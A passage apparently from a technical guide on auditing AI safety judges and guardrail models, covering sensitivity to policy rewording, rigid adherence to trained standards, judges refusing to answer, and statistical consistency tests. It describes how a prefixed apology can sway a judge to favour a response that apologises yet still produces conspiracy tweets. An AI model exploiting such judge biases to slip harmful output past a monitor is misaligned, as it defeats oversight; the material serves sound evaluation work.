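The excess was statistically significant for Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini, but only Gemini's was above 5%, the level the researchers had chosen in advance as large enough to matter in practice. GPT-5.6-sol, the only large model, had no excess.

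Some kinds of rewrite had larger effects than the averages across all three. Moving exceptions to the front produced 6.4% excess flips for Claude Haiku and 9.1% for DeepSeek, the most of any equivalent rewrite for each model. According to the paper's main text, this was also the worst rewrite for Gemini, but in the paper's tables, restructured sentences affected Gemini more (10.4% against 6.6%).

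In one case, an agent had republished copyrighted material from a public health website. DeepSeek passed the record on all three runs under the original policy, and again when the policy's sentences were restructured. It flagged the same record when synonyms were substituted or exceptions were moved to the front, on the grounds that the agent had not verified its authorization to use the material.

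These figures apply to one policy at one time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess of the four small judges to the largest (6.1%), while Claude Haiku's fell to 0.5%. When they collected new data under the original policy, Gemini's excess was 3.2% instead of 7.6%. They suggest that providers' model updates may explain such differences. An auditor should test the policy in use and repeat the test when the model changes.

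### How subtraction can hide a change

Subtracting rerun flips is necessary, but it can conceal sensitivity to wording in a judge that is already unsteady. Suppose a judge flags a case with probability *p* under the original policy and *q* under the rewrite, and its runs are independent. The chance of a flip between the two policies is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), and the chance of a flip on a rerun is 2*p*(1 − *p*). The difference is

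excess flips = (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*).

If *p* is 0.5, the excess is zero whatever effect the rewrite has, even if the judge now flags the case every time. If *p* is 0.1 and the rewrite lowers it to zero, the excess is −8%, which could cancel a real increase in another case. GPT-5.6-sol's average near zero is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that rewording had no effect on any case. An evaluator can avoid this problem by running each version several times and comparing how often the judge flags the case.

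Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that a misconfigured setting in a pilot study made a judge so inconsistent that the effect of rewording disappeared. They now interpret a result only if the judge agrees with itself on at least 90% of reruns. All five judges in the table would meet that standard.

The main study covers 25 general-purpose judges and 880 items, with each item judged twice under each of two equivalent instructions. After accounting for disagreement between reruns, rewording reduced agreement by 5.7 percentage points on yes-or-no questions about facts and by 18.1 points on 1-to-5 ratings of a summary's coherence. If safety judges behave similarly, an auditor should expect severity scores to depend more on wording than safe-or-unsafe verdicts do.

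### Which verdicts should have changed

Weng and colleagues gave each judge a strict policy of calling a case unsafe when in doubt and a lenient policy of leaning toward safe. Switching from strict to lenient changed 32% to 71% of verdicts. As expected, at least 99% of each judge's changes were from unsafe to safe, which shows that the judges were responding to the policy.

The researchers conclude that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart, but their results do not support this. Even after subtracting rerun flips from both rates, the policy switch changed more than four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did, for every judge. Wording could still sometimes sway a judge that understands the difference between the two kinds of change. Flip rates alone can't establish whether judges can tell them apart, because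 they don't show which verdicts should have changed.

ASSEBench allows a partial check because people labeled each record under both a strict and a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues call a record clear when the two labels match and ambiguous when they differ. When the policy changed from strict to lenient, the four small judges changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts on clear records, and not much more, 34% to 78%, on ambiguous ones. Some of these changes may be justified, since the two written policies may be further apart than the two human standards. But a judge that flagged every record under the strict policy and passed every record under the lenient one would also get a perfect score for direction.

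A narrower change to the policy gives a better test. Suppose the auditor adds an exception to the medicine judge's policy that lets an answer to a nurse exceed the dose on the label. The exception covers only two of the twelve kinds of case, those where the user is a nurse and the dose is over the limit, with or without a warning. The judge should pass both, and its verdicts on the other ten should stay the same. The auditor then reports the share of required changes that the judge made and the share of verdicts that changed without reason, less those expected to flip when the judge is rerun under the same policy. A judge that ignores the policy scores zero on both measures, and one that just becomes more lenient scores high on both.

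In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on guardrail models, small safety judges that screen messages to and from a chatbot. They took cases that violated a rule and deleted only that rule, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. When the researchers removed the whole policy instead, the models called most cases safe, so a judge's verdict can depend on whether there is a policy without depending on the specific rule that was broken.

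### The unreasonable flips and the composite score

Weng and colleagues also classify a flip as unreasonable if it occurs on a clear case under an equivalent rewrite. By this measure, 18% to 43% of the small judges' flips were unreasonable, as were 31% of the flips by GPT-5.6-sol, a larger judge. Weng and colleagues cite the 31% figure as evidence that scale does not solve the problem.

The 31% figure may come entirely from rerun variation, which the calculation doesn't subtract. Two-thirds of the ASSEBench cases in the larger judge's sample were clear, and three of the five rewrites were equivalent. If the judge's flips were random and fell evenly across cases and rewrites, 2/3 × 3/5 = 40% of them would count as unreasonable. Random flips are probably more common on ambiguous cases, which would bring the expected share below 40%, so 31% would be unsurprising even if all the flips came from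 rerun variation.

One appendix repeats the analysis with six reruns per case instead of three, and another leaves out the rewrites that moved exceptions, but neither subtracts the flips that reruns alone would produce. The share of flips that were unreasonable also doesn't show how many flips there were, since three out of ten and sixty out of two hundred both give 30%.

The excess flip rate on clear cases alone is a better measure. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini, all statistically significant. So the small judges do change some verdicts on clear cases because of wording. The paper does not give this figure for GPT-5.6-sol.

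The problem carries over into their Policy Invariance Score, which runs from 0 to 1. If *e* is the excess flip rate (counted as zero when negative), *w* is the share of strict-to-lenient flips in the wrong direction, and *u* is the unreasonable share, the score is

1 − 5 × (0.4*e* + 0.3*w* + 0.3*u*), or zero if that is negative.

GPT-5.6-sol scores 0.54, which the researchers label "fragile". Both *e* and *w* are zero for this judge, so its entire loss comes from *u*. GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70, but only half of its ASSEBench cases were clear, so random flips would produce a lower *u* for it than for the larger judge.

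Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the weights reflect their own view of how much each failure matters. They also chose the multiplier of 5 so that the worst result would land near zero. They report that judges' scores differ by more than a factor of 20, from 0.70 to 0.03 in the worst case for Gemini. Without the multiplier, those scores would be 0.94 and 0.81. They tried 2,000 random sets of weights, and GPT-5.4-mini almost always ranked first among the small judges, but every set used the same uncorrected *u*. An auditor should report the separate rates and leave out the composite.

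### Judges that keep their own standard

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found that judges can also fail in the opposite way, by barely responding when the policy changes. They gave 13 judges a conventional safety policy and two altered versions. One version classed all mentions of self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. The other classed any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including neutral questions such as where to find resources on self-harm. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the altered policies should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average.

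Removing the policy from the prompt made almost no difference to accuracy. The judges had apparently learned a similar standard in training and were applying it. An ordinary benchmark would not reveal this, because its labels usually follow much the same standard.

Most of these judges also kept nearly the same accuracy across three paraphrases of the prompt. This is a weaker test than counting how many verdicts flip, because accuracy can stay level while individual verdicts change in both directions. But it shows how a judge could seem reliable when the prompt is reworded and still not follow the policy.

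When a policy declared that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe, most judges applied it almost perfectly to a set of texts about sports and other subjects, so a general inability to follow instructions does not explain the results. Some judges had trouble applying the policy to harmful requests, which it allows. The Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of those wrong. A developer might want that behavior in a judge that strangers can instruct, but it's a problem for an organization with an unusual policy of its own.

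The words "safe" and "unsafe" may be part of the cause. When Alloula and colleagues asked the judges to sort prompts into categories 1 and 2, with no mention of safety, the altered policies changed more than twice as many verdicts. The new prompt also spelled out the category for each topic separately, so the labels were not the only difference. The extra changes did not always improve accuracy. When the judges assessed only prompts, accuracy under the self-harm and sexual content policy rose from 57.5% to 68.1%, but when they assessed responses as well, accuracy under the policy against any mention of a sensitive topic fell from 68.4% to 49.4%.

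These judges were more rigid than the ones that Weng and colleagues tested, which changed up to 71% of their verdicts. The two studies used different judges and material, but the difference in policies probably matters too. "Lean toward safe when in doubt" asks for a general change in strictness, while calling a request for self-harm resources unsafe contradicts something specific that the models learned in training. A judge may follow the first kind of change but not the second, so an auditor should include policy changes that contradict the usual standard.

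Reversing a criterion may have little effect on a small judge's verdicts. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a separate model rewrite grading criteria for medical answers to mean the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. Qwen2.5-7B is an old, small model, and some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty even though the researchers checked them by hand.

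Developers can train against this rigidity. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail model trained on examples that pair the same content with edited policies, each labeled under the policy it contains. A model that memorizes one fixed standard will get many of these examples wrong.

### Wording in the judged answer

The wording of the answer can also influence a judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, made superficial changes to chatbot responses and asked 11 judges which of two responses was safer. They added an apology at the start, a fake citation, or a closing offer of further help, or made the response longer without changing its meaning. They also swapped the order of the two responses. In one example, the chatbot apologizes, says it can't respond to a request for conspiracy tweets, and then writes the tweets.

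They first compared versions of each response with and without an apology, where the correct verdict is a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the apology so often that that version's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points. Most of the other judges also favored the apology, but Command R favored the version without it by 49 points.

This test exaggerates the practical effect because a slight preference can decide every comparison between near-identical responses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant therefore also compared responses from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's responses. This raised that model's win rate by up to 15 points. Swapping the order of the responses shifted win rates by up to 29 points, while longer responses and closing offers made little difference.

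Agreement with human labels did not reliably predict resistance to these changes. If most of the safe responses in a labeled set contain an apology, a judge can score well by looking for apologies. A majority vote among three judges with opposing biases reduced the effects of apologies and order but did not remove them. All 11 models are old, so the size of these biases may not carry over to current judges. The auditor can easily repeat the test on the medicine judge by putting "I'm sorry, I can't advise on doses" in front of an answer that recommends a harmful dose and checking that the verdict stays the same.

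### Controls for the prompt and the output

Many details of a prompt, such as the order of its parts, have nothing to do with the policy, and an auditor has to keep them constant or vary them deliberately. The auditor should present pairs of responses in both orders and also shuffle the rules in the policy. When Li and colleagues shuffled the rules, four guardrail models kept 66% to 89% of their verdicts, although those figures don't account for verdicts that would have changed on a rerun anyway. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%.

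The choice of labels needs the same care. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) had judges score texts on scales numbered in the usual direction or in reverse, with the description of each level unchanged. After converting the scores back to one scale, the study found that reversal did not improve agreement over a simple repeat in any of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. For a safety judge, the auditor can swap which of two neutral labels means "unsafe".

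Negated wording is a particular risk. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of judges that review Korean customer support conversations, compared rules stated positively with the same rules stated as negations. In one case the judge described the conversation correctly but applied the negated rule backward. When two equivalent rules yield opposite verdicts, one verdict must be wrong, so the auditor can find such errors without labels.

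The auditor's own prompts can contain this mistake. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one template reversed the meaning of the answer, which made every judge look inconsistent. The correct response also always came first, so a judge that chose the first response every time looked perfect.

The effects of a change in format can be mistaken for the effects of a change in wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that switching between two supposedly equivalent prompts changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 general-purpose comparisons, but one of the prompts included step-by-step instructions. An auditor who wants to measure the effect of wording alone should keep the requested reasoning and the output format identical.

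When Weng and colleagues added administrative notes (version numbers and review dates) to the policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed. For GPT-5.4-mini, 16 of the 21 changes were from safe to unsafe. Some of these changes are ordinary variation between reruns, but random variation would not usually be so lopsided.

A developer can reduce such effects by locking the policy into one form. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a system that converts a rubric into a locked scoring specification and then adjusts the scores. The system was generally stable when the researchers reworded or reordered the original rubric. Locking the specification keeps later verdicts comparable, but someone still has to check that it matches what the policy means.

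Finally, some outputs contain no readable verdict. Weng and colleagues asked for verdicts in JSON, a structured text format, and Gemini returned malformed JSON so often that they could not measure rerun variation for 55 of its 300 cases. Among the remaining cases, 153 of 735 equivalent rewrites also produced unreadable output. Gemini's excess flip rate was 7.6% with those rewrites excluded and 26.6% with each counted as a flip. An auditor should report both figures, since excluding the failures can make a judge look more stable than it is.

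The auditor should count refusals separately from malformed output, because the two need different remedies. A stricter output format may fix malformed replies, but it won't stop a judge from refusing to answer. In one of Bellibatlu and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet refused about 25% of the time and gave malformed output another 22%. The auditor should also find out what the deployed software does when it cannot read a verdict. If the software publishes the answer by default, each unreadable verdict has the same effect as a verdict of "safe".

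## Separating contradiction from random variation

The tests for cycles and factor violations assume that the judge would give the same verdict on a case every time. If verdicts can change between runs, a judge that follows one policy will sometimes give a set of verdicts that no policy fits. An auditor who finds a contradiction therefore needs to know whether it would persist over more reruns, and whether random variation around a single ranking could have produced it.

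### How noise imitates a cycle

Suppose a judge ranks three responses in a fixed order, A above B above C, but picks the wrong one of any pair 10% of the time, at random. Its picks form a cycle if it gets only the comparison of A with C wrong (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1%) or only that comparison right (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9%), for a total of 9%. In general, a judge that orders each pair correctly with probability *q* produces a cycle with probability *q*(1 − *q*).

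The auditor can reduce this by running each comparison five times and taking the majority.

| Pairs ordered correctly | Cycles, one run | Cycles, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 16% | 5% |
| 70% | 21% | 14% |
| 50% (coin flips) | 25% | 25% |

Longer lists of options make false alarms more likely. A judge with a fixed ranking of all five moderation actions and 90% accuracy on each pair would fail SARP on 45% of posts, even if the auditor offered only the ten pairs. Taking the majority of five runs would reduce that to 5%. With 97% accuracy on each pair, the judge would still fail on about one post in six on a single run. This is close to the 18% of moderation combinations that GPT-4o-mini failed in PrefGraph's benchmark, although many of its reversals followed a pattern that random errors would not produce.

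Safe-or-unsafe verdicts have the same problem. Suppose a judge should flag two versions of an answer, one more dangerous than the other, but randomly misses each 5% of the time. It will pass the more dangerous version and flag the other in nearly 5% of such pairs, which looks like a violation of a fortiori consistency.

Real judges make errors unevenly across cases. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four general-purpose judges ten times on each comparison in Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chatbot answers, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. Verdicts flipped at rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 4.9% overall but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever flipped, which implies that those were roughly one comparison in eight.

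Such flips largely cancel out in a benchmark's averages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the same models at the top of the leaderboard in all ten runs. But the flips do not average out when a filter blocks or publishes each answer based on one verdict, or when a consistency test compares individual verdicts.

Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns, but close pairs need more. If the judge orders a pair correctly only 70% of the time, it takes more than 30 runs per pair to bring the rate of false cycles below 1%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* ran two small OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 pairs of answers, chosen to be close in quality. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability, and 15 on the most variable questions. That study shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of the variation may come from position bias. An auditor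 with a limited budget could run every pair five times, then add runs where the verdicts were split, by a rule fixed in advance.

### Why temperature zero does not remove variation

A model at temperature zero always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so an identical prompt should produce an identical verdict. But commercial models still give varying answers at this setting, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. Weng and colleagues were also using temperature zero when they found the rerun variation of up to 6.8% in safety judges.

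The usual explanation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

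A company's servers process many users' requests together in batches. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that batch size affects how the chips divide up their sums, and therefore the order of addition. The same prompt can arrive in a large batch on one run and a small one on the next. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, notes that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the user can't control which batch the request joins.

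These differences affect only the last digits of the probabilities, so they change the chosen token only when two tokens are almost tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. If a judge writes out its reasoning first, a near-tie between two words early in that reasoning can change the argument and then the verdict. Ayyagari considers rounding a likely cause of the flips in the four judges, along with hardware changes and the way some models send each request through only part of their network, but did not test any of these causes.

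Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem, because the seed controls token sampling and doesn't affect rounding. *M-GATE* (2026), a paper on a multilingual benchmark for language models, reports that some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero. In models that do, this setting greatly reduces variation, limiting it to cases where two options are almost equally likely.

Temperature zero can also make a weak preference look firm. Suppose a judge gives response A a 51% chance of beating B, B a 51% chance of beating C, and C a 51% chance of beating A. At temperature zero, it will choose the 51% option almost every time, and the auditor will see a stable cycle. At temperature one, the same judge looks almost indifferent among the three responses. An auditor should therefore use the deployed setting to find out what users will experience. To measure how strong the preferences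 behind a cycle are, the auditor should use a higher temperature or the token probabilities.

### What reruns cannot remove

Rerunning a comparison averages out random error, but not a bias that pushes every run in the same direction. Suppose a judge tends to favor whichever response comes first, and the auditor always shows A before B, B before C, and C before A. The judge will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A hundred reruns will make this cycle look more certain, even though it comes only from the presentation order.

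The moral survey by Wasson and colleagues shows how large such a bias can be. They read the probabilities of the two answers directly, so their results had no sampling noise. In one set of stories, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of seven kinds of wrong. When they swapped the order of the two stories in every pair, physical harm fell to sixth.

Changing the temperature offers another check. A higher temperature makes sampling more random, so if sampling caused most of a judge's inconsistency, the inconsistency should grow as the temperature rises. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this with two general-purpose Qwen3 judges, measuring instability within pairs and violations of a single ordering. The scores barely changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9. On the harder set of questions, the smaller judge's instability score stayed between 0.378 and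 0.379, which suggests that sampling caused little of the instability.

An auditor can remove position bias from a test by showing each pair equally often in both orders. For other biases, the auditor can vary the suspected cause, such as response length, and compare the results. Auditors apply the same logic when they use excess flip rates to test the wording of a policy.

### Transitivity for probabilities

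When a judge's choices can vary, the auditor needs conditions on *P*(A, B), the probability that the judge picks A over B. Three are commonly used, and each corresponds to a different idea of what a coherent but variable judge is like.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that the majority choices form a ranking. If *P*(A, B) and *P*(B, C) are both at least ½, then *P*(A, C) must also be at least ½. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) notes that this condition is necessary and sufficient for there to be a utility function that gives the higher value to whichever option the model picks more often.

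Strong stochastic transitivity also restricts how decisive the choices are. If *P*(A, B) and *P*(B, C) are both at least ½, then *P*(A, C) must be at least as large as the larger of those two probabilities. The idea is that the judge should find A and C easier to tell apart because they are further apart in the ranking than either is from B.

The triangle inequality tests a random utility model, in which the judge draws a complete ranking at random for each choice and follows it. Consider the three picks around a cycle: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of them, since agreeing with all three would make the ranking circular. However the judge mixes its rankings, the average number of agreements cannot exceed two, so

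*P*(A, B) + *P*(B, C) + *P*(C, A) ≤ 2.

Every ranking also agrees with at least one of the three picks, so the sum cannot be less than 1.

If each probability around the cycle is 0.6, the sum is 1.8 and a mixture of rankings can explain the choices. For example, the judge could draw ABC, BCA or CAB with equal chances 80% of the time, and one of their reverses, also with equal chances, the other 20%. The judge's majority choices would then form a cycle even though no single ranking contains one. If each probability is 0.9, the sum is 2.7, and no mixture of rankings can produce it. The highest probability that a mixture can give to all three choices in the cycle is two thirds.

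The conditions can give different results for the same judge.

| *P*(A, B) | *P*(B, C) | *P*(C, A) | Weak | Strong | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | no | no | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.4 | yes | no | no |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | no | no | no |

The judge in the second row usually prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, so its majority choices contain no contradiction. It fails strong stochastic transitivity only because it is less decisive about A and C than about the other pairs. That could happen if A and B are identical except for a warning, which makes them easy to compare, while A and C differ in many ways. An auditor should not report such a failure as a cycle.

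With five or fewer options, pairwise choice probabilities can come from a mixture of rankings exactly when they satisfy the triangle inequalities. An auditor can therefore test the moderation judge's five actions by checking, for each of the ten triples, whether the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A add up to between 1 and 2. With six or more options, the probabilities must also satisfy further inequalities.

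Adding an option to the menu gives another check. Any ranking that puts "suspend" above both "remove" and "approve" also puts it above "remove". So if the judge's choices come from a mixture of rankings, adding "approve" to a menu of "suspend" and "remove" can't make the judge more likely to choose "suspend". If the judge almost always picks "remove" from the pair but almost always picks "suspend" once "approve" is available, no mixture of rankings can account for its choices.

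Observed frequencies only estimate these probabilities. If a judge draws from the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, each probability around the cycle is two thirds, so the sum is 2, exactly at the limit. With five runs per pair, this judge has a 10% chance of making each of the three picks at least four times, which would put the observed sum at 2.4 or more. With 20 runs per pair, the chance of making each pick at least 80% of the time falls to 0.3%. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* accounts for this variation by comparing how well the data support each condition with how well they support a model that allows any pattern of choices.

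### Testing for one noisy ranking

Reward models and most leaderboards assume that each response has one underlying score and that any inconsistent choices are random noise. Chawla and colleagues tested this assumption on seven open-weight models, using jokes, dilemmas about a runaway car, the populations of US cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items. They asked each model to choose between the items in every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

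For each model and task, they ordered the items by how often each one won, then measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity across every set of three items. Random variation alone produces some shortfall. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve in which the probability of choosing one item over another could only rise with the gap between the two items' average win rates, simulated 1,000 sets of choices from it, and measured the shortfall in each.

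The models' shortfalls were larger than the simulations could explain. They remained larger when the researchers analyzed each combination of prompt and presentation order separately, so pooling different prompts did not cause the excess. But the excess varied greatly. It was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway-car dilemmas, 2.6 points for GPT-OSS 20B on the same task, and only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The simulations rely on an approximation that works best when the items' underlying scores are close together, so the smallest excesses could be a product of the method.

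These results do not rule out all random utility models. Chawla and colleagues write that all such models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but they use the term for a narrower family, in which each item has a fixed score and the noise added to every score is independent and drawn from the same distribution. Strong stochastic transitivity holds for that family because the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the gap between their scores.

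In the broader sense used here, a random utility model can draw its rankings from any distribution and need not satisfy even the weak condition, as the 0.6 cycle shows. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) makes the same distinction. It derives stochastic transitivity from independent, identically distributed noise, then looks for a broader model that allows intransitive choices. The test by Chawla and colleagues is therefore strong evidence against a single ranking with that kind of noise, but it does not rule out mixtures of rankings.

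The researchers propose such a mixture as their alternative. For each comparison, the model draws one of up to five sets of scores, then either picks an option at random with equal odds or chooses using the same logistic formula as reward models. To test this, the researchers held out a fifth of the item pairs at a time and predicted the choices on them. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single set of scores. The improvement was largest on the dilemmas and half-lives, with little or none on jokes and city populations.

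The effective number of rankings on the dilemmas ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, close to the maximum the statistical model allowed. Several rankings do not necessarily reflect several sets of values, because confusion about facts can also produce them. When ranking cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the 19th largest, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

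The mixture does not explain every result either. Gemma 4 31B's choices on the dilemmas failed the test for one noisy ranking by 3.3 points, yet the mixture fitted to them contained only one ranking. The researchers acknowledge that noise correlated between items could be mistaken for separate rankings, and that nothing outside the choices confirms that the rankings exist.

### Testing mixtures directly

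Wasson and colleagues checked whether any mixture of rankings could produce their models' moral choices, without assuming a particular formula. Only 13 of the 60 sets of choices passed, whereas the majority choices in 36 sets fitted a single ranking. The mixture test can be harder to pass because it also constrains the strength of each preference. Under it, a judge that always picks A over B and B over C must also always pick A over C. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each passed on five of their 12 sets, Grok on three, and Gemini and Llama 4 on none.

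These results are less favorable to mixtures than those of Chawla and colleagues, perhaps partly because Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to choices pooled across prompts and presentation orders. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities across severity levels and presentation orders, a mixture of rankings fitted four of the five models, including Gemini, which had failed on every individual set. Averaging pulls extreme probabilities toward the middle, where the triangle inequality is easier to satisfy. An auditor should therefore test for a mixture within one fixed prompt and order before testing the pooled data.

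A stricter standard may suit a safety judge that is supposed to apply one written policy. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether each model followed a single ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. Eight of the 60 sets met this standard, six of them from GPT-5.2. Showing that a safety judge's choices fit several coexisting rankings would not establish what it means for the judge to have them.

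### When two kinds of question imply different values

Stated values can contradict each other even when they never form a cycle. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of a traveler's or tenant's priorities and asked for prices on that person's behalf. In some questions, the models estimated the most the person would pay for one flight, apartment or hotel room. In others, they saw two offers and estimated how much the price of one would have to change to make them equally attractive.

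If a model's answers all come from one set of values, its answers to the two kinds of question must agree. Suppose the model says that a traveler would pay $200 for one room and $300 for another, and both are listed at the same price. The price of the better room could then rise by $100 before the traveler stopped preferring it. If the model is asked directly for that increase and its answers average $40, no single value for each room fits all its answers.

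The researchers asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers. They then fitted a dollar value to each item so that the values together matched those averages as closely as possible, and measured the remaining error. To see how much error random variation alone would leave, they used a bootstrap, which creates artificial data by resampling real data. They shifted each question's answers so that their average equaled the one implied by the fitted values, keeping the variation around it unchanged. They then resampled the answers, refitted the values and measured the error again, 2,000 times. If the real error was larger than almost all the simulated ones, they rejected the hypothesis that a single set of values explained the answers.

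Each model was given nine such tests, one for each combination of three product types and three descriptions of a person. The misfit in the table is the typical error as a percentage of listed prices. The last two columns, which cover 48 pairs of offers, show how often the direct answer differed by more than chance from the answer implied by the item prices, and how often the two answers clearly favored opposite offers.

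| Model | Tests rejected | Misfit: flights | Misfit: apartments | Misfit: hotels | Answers differ | Opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 9 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 of 9 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 9 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9 of 9 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
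| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 of 9 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 4 of 9 | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Qwen failed the fewest tests but had the largest misfit on flights and hotels. Its answers apparently varied more from run to run, so a misfit of the same size was easier to attribute to chance. An auditor who counted only failed tests would have picked Qwen as the most consistent of the six.

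More calls would not have made the disagreement go away. With *n* calls per question, and equal variation on every question, the expected squared error is

*k*σ²/*n* + *D*,

where σ² is the variance between calls, *k* is a constant below 1 that allows for the fitting, and *D* is the average squared discrepancy that no set of values can remove. Raising *n* shrinks only the first term.

Part of *D* may come from the test's assumption that a dollar matters equally at every price, which rules out a fixed budget. The hotel questions included prices of up to $1,000 a night. If a model's answers reflected a traveler who could not afford that much, they might be sensible and still fit no single set of values. People's stated prices also depend on how a question is framed, and the study did not compare the models with people.

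An auditor could adapt the price test for a judge that gives severity scores, although neither Chawla and colleagues nor Ford and colleagues studied safety verdicts. The medicine judge would score single answers from 0 to 100 and, in separate sessions, estimate how many points worse one answer is than another. Suppose two answers average 40 and 70 when scored separately, but the judge puts the difference at 10 points when comparing them. A benchmark built on the scores would then rate the second answer 30 points more severe than the first, while a reward model trained on the comparisons would learn a gap of only 10.

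## How much a passed test proves

A coherent judge can fail a test because of random variation, and an incoherent judge can pass one that gives it too few chances to contradict itself. How much a pass proves therefore depends on the test's power, which is the probability of detecting incoherence of a stated kind and size. A pass is very weak evidence of coherence if a judge that chose its verdicts by coin flip would probably pass too.

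### What random choices would score

Economists often measure a test's power with Bronars's method from *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (1987). They keep the questions the same and generate many sets of random answers. The share of sets that fail is the test's Bronars power.

For pairwise comparisons, the probability that random picks are free of cycles can be calculated without simulation. A judge that compares every pair of *n* responses makes *m* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 picks, so random picking has 2ᵐ equally likely outcomes. Exactly *n*! of these are free of cycles, one for each possible ranking, so the probability is *n*!/2ᵐ.

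| Test | Questions | Random choices that pass | Bronars power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 options, all pairs | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 options, all pairs | 6 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 5 options, all pairs | 10 | 11.7% | 88.3% |
| 6 options, all pairs | 15 | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| 5 options, all pairs and five menus of three | 15 | 0.05% | 99.95% |

Adding a question with three options strengthens the test more than adding one with two, because a random pick agrees with a given ranking only a third of the time with three options, compared with half the time with two. PrefGraph's moderation test had the form shown in the last row, and GPT-4o-mini passed it 82% of the time, so it was clearly not choosing at random.

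Small tests can still be useful when many are combined. A random judge has a 75% chance of passing a test with three responses to one prompt, but only a 0.3% chance of passing such a test on every one of 20 prompts.

Selten's index adjusts a pass rate for how easy the test was by subtracting the pass rate of random choices. Suppose one judge compares every pair of three actions and passes on 90% of posts, while another compares every pair of five actions and passes on 60%. The first judge's index is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 and the second's is 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48, so the second judge's results are better evidence of coherence despite the lower pass rate.

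### When most cases are easy

Few safety judges give random verdicts. Most cases are easy, and a judge can decide all of those coherently while contradicting itself on cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

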